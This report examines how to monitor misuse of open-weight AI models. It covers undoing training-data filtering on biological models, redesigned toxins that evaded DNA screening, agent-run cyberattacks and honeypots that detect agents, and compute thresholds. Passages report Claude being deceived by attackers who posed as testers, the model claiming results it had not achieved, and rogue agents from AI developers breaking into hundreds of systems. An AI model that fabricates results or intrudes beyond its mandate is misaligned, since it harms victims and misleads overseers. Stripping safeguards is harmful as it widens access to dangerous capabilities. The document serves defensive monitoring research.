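The low figure for safeguards is less alarming because many of these tools have no obvious harmful use. RAND's index suggests that only about a quarter of the leading tools are a serious concern. Epoch AI's figures are approximate because language models extracted the data for 1,124 of the entries without a full human check, although people checked every entry that reported safeguards.

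### Designed viruses and disguised toxins

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these outcompeted the natural virus used as the template.

This is strong evidence that AI can design a simple, working virus, but much weaker evidence that it can design one that infects people. The template has only 11 genes, biologists have studied it for decades, and it grows in bacteria that are easy to keep. Experts also fine-tuned the models, chose which designs to build and did the laboratory work.

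A month later, a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study of the software that DNA synthesis companies use to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. The team used design tools to rewrite 72 harmful proteins, producing tens of thousands of versions with different sequences but similar predicted shapes. Four screening programs missed many of them. The software's makers patched most of the programs before the study came out, and detection rose to about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

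The study showed that screening software had fallen behind design tools anyone could download, and it gave the software's makers time to respond. Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so the study did not show that they would be toxic. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four patched programs, using short fragments of redesigned proteins. Two programs reliably detected fragments of 50 DNA letters, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still thinks screening needs methods that don't depend on matching sequences.

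### Leaving human viruses out of the training data

Evo 2's developers tried to limit misuse by removing viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Anyone can download the model, so other researchers tested whether fine-tuning could restore the model's ability to work with those viruses.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 harmful human viruses and tested how well it predicted the next letter in the genomes of 12 others. Random guessing among DNA's four letters scores 4, and lower scores are better. Evo 2 scored 3.83 before fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, and 3.55 after. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions could be due to chance.

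Another test was whether the fine-tuned model could recognise mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies. Given one mutation that does and one that doesn't, the model would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80% for EVEscape, a specialised tool. The fine-tuning therefore recovered some of the ability, but less than an existing tool provides.

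Wei and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned Evo 2 on some species in a genus of viruses, it quickly learned to predict another species in the same genus, using less than one GPU-hour. It did much worse on a different genus. In one such test, 1,000 training steps improved its score by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

In March 2026, Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the work of Black and colleagues with the coding agent Claude Code. It took a weekend and about $760. The agent assembled the data, ran the training and never refused. The improvement on unseen viruses was again small enough to be due to chance, and Righetti and colleagues think the risk from the modified model is low because better public tools exist. Lukosiute also benefited from code that other researchers had since published. The experiment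 is still good evidence that people without specialist training can now undo this kind of safeguard.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, ran the most careful test in October. They trained their own protein models with and without viral proteins, so they knew exactly how much performance each had lost to filtering. Filtering worked better on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, and they lost almost nothing on other proteins. But restoring the lost performance took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model, at 3 billion parameters.

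| Experiment | Model | Ability recovered | Time or cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and colleagues | Evo 2 | Slight, and below a specialised tool | Several weeks for an expert |
| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2 | Rapid for close relatives, little for distant ones | Under one GPU-hour for close relatives |
| Righetti and colleagues | Evo 2 | Slight on unseen viruses | A weekend and about $760 |
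| Maiwald and colleagues | Their own protein models | Nearly all | Under $80 of computing |

Filtering is therefore a weak safeguard when the excluded data is public. It may work better when the data is hard to get, because the models in both Wei's and Maiwald's experiments learned mostly about the kinds of virus they were trained on. Restricting access to sensitive new datasets could then offer more protection than leaving old public sequences out of a model's training data.

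### Signals before anyone orders DNA

New datasets may be the earliest warning sign of dangerous biological models. Epoch AI thinks that progress in these models depends more on data than on compute, which also makes compute limits a poor guide to their danger. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 could now cost as little as $50,000, which a small team can afford, while the protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion to collect. If a laboratory publishes the first large dataset on how mutations affect a dangerous virus, a monitoring team should expect models trained on it and ask specialists what those models could do.

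New tools are easier to follow. Epoch AI's inventory implies roughly 65 releases a month, few enough for one specialist to read every abstract. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* offers a daily updated file of its wider dataset. A sensible place to start is with tools that predict pathogen properties and models trained on GISAID, a database of flu and coronavirus sequences. The inventory has 38 of those. RAND is building an observatory that will eventually search the web for new tools, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for governments.

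Software added to an existing tool can matter as much as a new tool. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) tested one such addition on 71 combinations of models and settings. The added software clearly improved predictions of how well cells produce viral proteins and how active those proteins are. It made almost no difference to predictions of immune escape, where the best average correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.046, close to zero. A monitoring team should record each dangerous trait separately, because an overall score would hide the lack of progress on the most worrying one.

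Laboratory confirmation is better evidence than any prediction, and the most useful number is the share of designs that work when built. In the experiment with bacterial viruses, that share was about 5%, so each success required building about 19 designs. At 50%, each success would require two, and a small laboratory could do work that now needs a large one. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* predicts that success rates will get much closer to 100%, but also says basic measurements of what these models can do are missing. Teams could collect success rates from published work on harmless proteins and viruses without anyone testing a dangerous design.

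Chatbots that can operate biological design tools are a warning sign because more people will be able to use the tools. SecureBio's public dashboard of chatbots' biology scores includes tests of agents. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that coding agents have made design tools easier to use, while some companies' policies have slowed public access to agents that run them. Those policies won't apply once an open-weight agent can do the same work, so evaluators should give each strong open-weight model a harmless design task and the tools to complete it. They should also test whether the model can modify a tool, as Claude Code did, because Righetti and colleagues found no sign that developers systematically check for this.

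In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biological research with Claude (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). But someone who runs both an open-weight agent and a design tool on their own machine may leave no trace until they need materials.

### Suspicious DNA orders

To turn a design into something physical, a person usually has to order DNA or make it on a benchtop machine. An order is more direct evidence of intent than a download, but it leaves the least time to act. Vaccine researchers also need sequences from dangerous viruses, so many flagged orders will be innocent, and the supplier has to check who the customer is as well as what they ordered.

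Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States until November 5, 2026, when the government announced that federally funded researchers must buy from approved suppliers that screen orders and customers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it but thinks the minimum length for screened sequences leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use or ways of altering DNA that don't require synthesis.

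The policy also leaves out privately funded buyers. NTI says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could include them using existing text. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026) expects in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market rules may lead foreign suppliers to screen as well.

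*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to suppliers that screen, a supplier chosen at random would have about a 72% chance of catching a dangerous order. That is useful, but a refused customer could still try another supplier, so suppliers need a way to report refusals to one another or to an agency.

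Monrad and colleagues also want public disclosures to be vague enough that nobody can tell which suppliers are weak. A monitoring team should therefore ask privately for totals, such as how many orders were refused each quarter and how many led to an investigation. These numbers could rise because of better software or more customers, so the team also needs the total number of orders and the dates of software updates.

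Watermarks might eventually help suppliers recognise AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that adds a hidden watermark to a protein without spoiling its function. It would help with tools whose developers control how they run, but users of an open-weight tool could probably switch it off.

### How much laboratory skill still matters

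Someone with a good design and the right DNA still has to make the design work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much chatbots help with this. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that imitate making a virus from a known sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use leading chatbots with their safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet.

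Of the participants with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The chatbot group got further on most intermediate steps, and a later analysis estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

Most forecasters and specialists had expected a larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 experienced forecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology, whose median forecast was that 27% of the chatbot group would finish. Chatbots had done much better on written tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But novices do gain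 a lot from chatbots in computer-based tasks, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that chatbots made them about four times as accurate.

The laboratory result may not hold for newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chats for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing the right DNA. Only 29 had used the right DNA and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore about 41%, not the 21% the original figures implied. Bad advice from chatbots contributed to many of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

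Their colleagues at SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives them some support, since five novices finished the core tasks with no help beyond the internet. But 144 of the 153 participants did not finish, despite having a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to practise. Inexperience still stops most people, at least for a few months, though it would not stop everyone in a large enough group.

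Automation may reduce the need for skill. Researchers in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built and stocked the lab and fixed some of its failures, and that the demonstrations did not involve living cells. The demonstrations don't show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

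None of these studies tests the people most likely to benefit from design tools, who already have laboratory experience. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of experienced biologists with AI help, so the novice results are weak evidence about the risk from these tools. Repeating the 2025 trial each year with current models, and adding a group of trained biologists who can use design tools on a harmless problem, would directly measure how fast the barrier is falling.

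## Reading attack reports and other incident data

Attack reports are lagging signals of use because they describe harm that has already begun, whereas a suspicious DNA order can reveal an attack that someone is still preparing. But the reports are useful for early warning because they show which models and scaffolds attackers choose and how much of the work they delegate to them. Attackers also reuse methods that work, so potential victims can learn what to watch for from reports of earlier attacks.

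### What AI companies can see of misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into organisations' systems. About two months later, it described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted roughly 30 institutions, including financial companies and government agencies, and did not always succeed, according to The Blaze. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

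Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions, which let it estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It also found that Claude sometimes claimed results it had not achieved. A victim would struggle to learn either fact, since it sees only what reaches its own systems.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models and can shut down accounts. A developer can do neither when someone downloads its model and runs it privately. If attackers switched from Claude to GLM-5.3 on rented machines, Anthropic would report less misuse even if the number of attacks stayed the same. A monitoring team should treat a fall in reported misuse as good news only if other sources also show a fall.

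### What security firms find

In July 2026, someone used open-source agents to attack Taiwan's government. Dream, an Israeli security company, published its findings on August 12. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files generated during the operation. The attack software launched 12 waves over roughly four days, with up to eight agents working in parallel on different targets and techniques. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* explains that the operator combined two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and added software to coordinate the agents. The agents started from information that a government login portal exposed to the public and mapped 21 systems connected to it.

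Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack the next day. Its statement, quoted in Al-Monitor (2026), describes a mix of manual work and agent-assisted attacks. Tenable's account makes the attack sound more autonomous, but the two are compatible because the recovered files record what the agents did and may contain no trace of the operator's own work. The ministry's confirmation matters because Dream and Tenable both sell security products and benefit from alarming findings.

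Hermes Agent appeared in two other investigations. Hunt.io, a company that looks for attackers' servers, published *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* after finding three open directories on a server in Hong Kong between July 9 and 13, 2026. Their contents indicated that the operator had got into several of the ministry's systems and that Hermes had done most of the work. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described another attacker whose first attempts failed. Hermes then searched ten product families for known critical flaws by itself and chose seven. The campaign achieved little, but the process worked from start to finish.

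In response to these cases, a monitoring team can run the strongest open-weight models inside Hermes Agent on its standard tests. The cases are less useful for judging how common such attacks are. Tenable groups seven incidents under three actors, so the number of incidents could grow without an increase in attackers.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it depends on attackers' mistakes. Hunt.io could study the Thai operation while it was under way only because the operator had left the directories open. A more careful attacker would have left much less to find, and the most capable attackers are probably careful.

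### Decoys and malware that calls a model

A decoy computer, or honeypot, looks like a poorly protected machine but has no real users, so almost anyone who tries to break in is an attacker or a researcher. Some decoys are also used to check whether the visitor is an AI agent, by showing the visitor an unusual instruction. An ordinary attack script can't follow the instruction, and a person would take longer than a model, so a quick and correct response suggests an agent.

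Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this method in a trial of about three months that began in 2024. It recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the figure is useful mainly as a baseline. A team could repeat the trial with the same decoys to see whether the figure has grown.

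Decoys record each visit as it happens, so the team running them gets the data with almost no delay. But small counts are noisy, and a rise from eight agents to 16 could easily be due to chance, though a rise to 80 could not. Decoys also miss attackers who go straight for a chosen target, as in Taiwan, and agents whose operators have taught them to ignore unexpected instructions.

Malware that calls a model provides more direct evidence, because the program has to contain the model's name or address. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described a malicious program called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to government officials. The program sent written descriptions of tasks to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service and ran the commands the model returned. The team learned of the emails on July 10 and published its findings a week later. It linked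 the program, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group.

LameHug was traceable because it contacted an outside service. Malware that uses a model on the infected machine, as the University of Toronto prototype did, does not contact such a service, so investigators can identify the model only if they recover the files.

Finding AI-powered malware doesn't prove that anyone has used it in an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. PromptLock ran on the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. About a week later, it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. Although PromptLock was good evidence that an open-weight model could drive ransomware, it gave no evidence that criminals were using one.

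### Incident reports and databases of flaws

Incident digests collect reports from many places. CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of European Union institutions, analysed 385 reports for its *Cyber Brief 26-09* (2026). The brief covered August and appeared quickly, on September 3. But it relied entirely on open sources, so it could not include attacks that nobody had made public.

Vulnerability databases list publicly reported software flaws, and some also record whether attackers are known to have exploited them. In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

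A steady share of a much larger total means that attackers exploited more flaws. If the share was 1.4% in both years, they exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The 2026 figure may also rise, because attackers have had only weeks to exploit the flaws recorded in October and November.

These databases have large gaps. They leave out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. They may also miss attacks like the one in Taiwan, where agents began with information that a portal exposed, because such an exposure may not count as a flaw in any product. They seldom record whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model.

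Some uses of AI never reach a security database. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. Her study draws on 57 interviews with 27 people, according to Ingram's newsletter summary. One commander had asked a chatbot how his fighters' motorcycles could cross the trenches around military bases. After practising, the fighters crossed a trench and took the base. No AI company or security firm would have recorded this as an AI attack.

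Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich in summer 2025 and early 2026 that they had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

| Use of AI | When it happened or investigators learned of it | When the public learned | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage with Claude | Mid-September 2025 | Mid-November 2025 | Two months |
| LameHug | July 10, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | One week |
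| Attack on Taiwan | July 2026 | August 12, 2026 | Two to six weeks |
| Boko Haram's use of chatbots | Years before the interviews | July 10, 2026 | Years |

The first two delays start from when investigators noticed the attack, so the true delays were longer. The table also leaves out undiscovered attacks, some of which may have the longest delays.

### Tracing an attack to a particular open model

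Investigators usually want to know who carried out an attack. A team that monitors open-weight models also needs to know which model the attacker used, which is often harder to establish.

The best evidence is the attacker's own files. In the case Unit 42 investigated, the attacker had used a DeepSeek model to direct Hermes Agent, and breached.company reports that the recovered material included access keys, command history and the agent's logs. Investigators can find the exact model version in settings and logs, and can trace a key to the company that provided it. If they seize a machine with the weights on it, they can also compare fingerprints to find the parent model, even if someone has renamed the file.

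The name of the agent software is much weaker evidence. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent can both run many different models, so knowing that someone used them in Taiwan doesn't reveal which models they were running. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Dream said the attacker had used public AI models, which could include closed models that anyone can pay to use. Dream also concluded from the language in the files that the operator worked in Chinese, but that is very little evidence of which model the operator used.

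Standard attribution methods work even less well when an AI agent acts without an attacker directing it. Analysts normally map a suspect's contacts and infer a motive. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no such contacts and that its aims depend on training that outsiders may not be able to see. It suggests tracing the agent's developer as a partial substitute.

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that it had detected an autonomous attack against it. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI could identify the models because it ran them. If the attack had come from GLM-5.3 running on someone's private machine, no developer would have had records to check.

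Such accidents also make the statistics harder to interpret. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents from four big American AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got into hundreds of systems belonging to businesses and public bodies during 2026. A count of AI-driven intrusions that mixed these with deliberate attacks would be a poor measure of what criminals do with open weights.

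Misuse of closed models is also easier to attribute, which makes it look more common relative to misuse of open-weight models than it is. Suppose attackers carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones. If AI companies caught 30 of the closed-model attacks and investigators could identify the model in three of the open-weight attacks, the public record would show ten times as much misuse of closed models as of open-weight ones. A monitoring team should therefore record how each model was identified, with "unknown" as a separate category.

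Even when investigators are sure which model an attacker used, they may not know how much it helped. The attacker in Unit 42's case might have done just as well with an older model or a conventional scanning tool. The model's contribution is clearer when the attack required a skill that earlier open-weight models lacked.

### The dispute over harm after GLM-5.3

In early October 2026, a little over a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the feared wave of attacks had not come. GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing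 trends.

Lambert had been sceptical since the spring, but even in April he accepted, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that the threat to computer systems was far more tangible than earlier fears about open models and biology.

A surge of critical vulnerabilities followed, which people called "Black October". It included serious flaws in PHP and GitLab, which underpin many websites and software projects. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it. He decided "fine" was the wrong word for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period, and he now predicted an expensive change in how the industry works with software. He saw reports that emergency responders were overstretched as a sign that the system was working, and he still thought open models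 helped to balance attack and defence.

Lambert also quoted the warnings he considered exaggerated. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written, more cautiously, that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". In September it published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks. Lambert found Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable, but wrote that the chaos had so far affected only those running large digital products.

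In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe makes a different case against complacency about open-weight models. He writes that attackers who can run models themselves can look for unknown flaws without anyone watching, get help writing malware, and run long fraud schemes with little human effort. He does not think the answer is to concentrate on keeping frontier models away from attackers.

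Lambert's test was whether open models would cripple computer infrastructure in ways nobody had seen before. He and Saxe could both be right, because most of the harms Saxe describes, such as fraud, wouldn't cripple infrastructure even if they became very common.

Lambert's October claim also came too early. Anthropic took two months to publish its account of the 2025 espionage campaign. At that pace, an attack using GLM-5.3 that began in mid-September would have become public in mid-November, well after he wrote. The lack of reported attacks in September was therefore weak evidence of safety.

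The delay before GLM-5.3's weights came out also weakens his conclusion about April. Defenders had nearly five months to prepare, some of them with access to Mythos Preview itself. Little visible harm in September is at best evidence that a release after such a delay is tolerable, and much weaker evidence about what would have happened without the delay.

October's surge doesn't prove Lambert's critics right either. Vulnerability databases usually gain an entry because someone reported a flaw so that others could fix it, and open models did some of that work. Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, according to Axios. And as Lambert points out, an exploit like the one GLM-5.3 built for Firefox is only one step in an attack, because the attacker still has to bring victims to a malicious page.

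VulnCheck's figures show that people are finding far more flaws than a year ago, but attackers are not exploiting a larger share of them. That counts against the most dramatic predictions for 2026. Still, the number of exploited flaws has probably about doubled, which fits Lambert's own description of an acceleration and is hard to call fine. The figures can't show how much damage each exploited flaw caused or whether GLM-5.3 contributed to the increase.

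A better test would measure how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public. GLM-5.3 could turn some Firefox fixes into working attacks within two days. If criminals are using it this way, the typical interval should have shortened after late August. Closed models could also shorten it, but a clear change in September, with no comparable change after their releases, would suggest that open-weight models were the cause. If the interval did not shorten over the following year, that would be fairly good evidence for Lambert's side.

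### Writing a warning that can be proved wrong

Lambert called his opponents' warnings a falsifiable prediction, but most of the warnings gave no date or measure of harm. Official warnings can be just as vague. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said the world was only months away from AI dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By December, believers and sceptics could disagree about whether this had come true, and neither could prove the other wrong.

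Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Juelich and their co-authors, on October 15, 2026. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI and cyber, biological or chemical means may occur. Casper told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come partly from existing laws on frontier AI, so officials may have to decide whether an event meets them anyway.

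In late October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. If the reports are right, the theft easily passed the damage threshold, but it would count only if investigators found that AI had made it possible and that the motive was terrorism. Without a definition fixed beforehand, people who expected an AI disaster could have claimed the theft as one.

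Casper also said the authors think the harm will probably come through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, the fields that AI companies and government institutes already test. They think the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This second prediction is hard to prove wrong because it excludes only well-safeguarded closed models, and few people would describe a model's safeguards as good after it was used in a major attack. The prediction would be stronger if it specified in advance which safeguards count as good, or gave separate probabilities for open and closed models.

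The focus on three fields also leaves out conventional attacks. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI labs should weigh conventional threats about as heavily as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Juelich's own interviews support this, since the fighters who crossed the trench used motorcycles. If a group used a chatbot to plan a bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would pass the casualty threshold but fall outside the paper's nine predictions.

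Predictions about how the first attack will happen can be checked only after it has happened. A monitoring team also needs predictions that it can check on a fixed date. For example, it might predict a 15% chance that, by June 30, 2027, an attacker will use an open-weight model to build an exploit and cause at least $100 million in damage in a single cyberattack. The attack would count only if two independent investigations identified the model. The team would wait until December 31 to judge the result, because reports often come out months after an attack.

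A "no" on that date could still mean that investigators never identified the model, so the team should pair the prediction with one that doesn't depend on attribution. For instance, it might predict that by the end of 2027, attackers will have exploited at least 2.5% of the flaws recorded in the first half of that year. If the share stayed near 1.4%, the prediction would be wrong, whichever models the attackers had used.

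## Where compute thresholds give no warning

Attack reports come after the harm, but several governments try to find dangerous models much earlier by using compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. Thresholds can give early notice of what the largest developers are building, but they reveal very little about modified models, agent software or small specialised projects.

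### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider, usually the company that offers it in the EU, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

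Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't estimate that compute and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The one-third rule and the 10^23 FLOP threshold come from guidelines that are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

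These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

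The upper threshold has critics on several sides. France and Germany have pushed to raise it, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the threshold remains at 10^25. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross it within months.

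Until January 2025, a US federal order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, also uses the 10^26 threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

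New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but New York's won't be enforced until January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026*, and most of the Illinois provisions start on the same date, according to Wilson Sonsini. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says it is unclear whether the federal government will challenge any of the three laws.

### The argument behind the thresholds

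The case for a compute threshold has three premises. A model's power to cause serious harm depends on its capability, capability depends on training compute, and large amounts of compute are hard to hide. If all three hold, a regulator can find the dangerous models by looking for the large training runs.

The usual estimate of training compute is:

training FLOP = 6 × N × D

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses, two to process the token and four to learn from it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it had used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

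The table applies the formula to fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, and to the largest Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The figures for the other models come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are outside estimates. Covenant-72B is an open model that its developers trained over the internet.

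| Training | FLOP | Against the EU's 10^25 | Against the states' 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10^19 | 240,000 times below | 2.4 million times below |
| Distilling R1 into Qwen | 7.7 × 10^20 | 13,000 times below | 130,000 times below |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times below | 210 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 times below | 30 times below |
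| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 times above | 5 times below |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 times above | 3 times below |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 times above | 1.5 times below |

None of these reaches the states' threshold. When Rahman wrote in May 2026, Llama 3.1-405B was still the published open model with the most training compute, so California's threshold had probably not covered any open-weight model by then. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, the threshold did not cover GPT-5, a leading closed model, either.

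The first premise holds better for some harms than for others. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, old data-centre GPUs that together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for any of these campaigns. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small would succeed. Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that lawmakers wrote them with catastrophes in mind, and that fraud needs other laws.

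### Modified and distilled models

The one-third rule almost never applies to a small group. Fine-tuning trains the same model on new text, so using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as many tokens. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion tokens, or 50,000 times the 100 million in the table.

The rule can also miss large gains in ability. An Epoch AI article, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, describes how DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by training V3 further through trial and error. This raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute used to train V3. Another company that downloaded V3 and did the same work would not have become a provider under the EU's guidelines.

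California's law is stricter as written. It adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the original model's total, so any derivative of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would seem to count as a frontier model, however small the change. But the law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and few people who modify models have that much.

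The Commission set the threshold high to spare ordinary modifiers the paperwork required of developers, and some evidence supports that choice. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that fine-tuning has to reach about 14% of the original compute before it raises a language model's general performance by even 2%. Most modified models differ from the original only in having lost their refusals. But an average over general tests is a poor measure of any one dangerous skill, and small teams have already made open models considerably better at hacking exercises.

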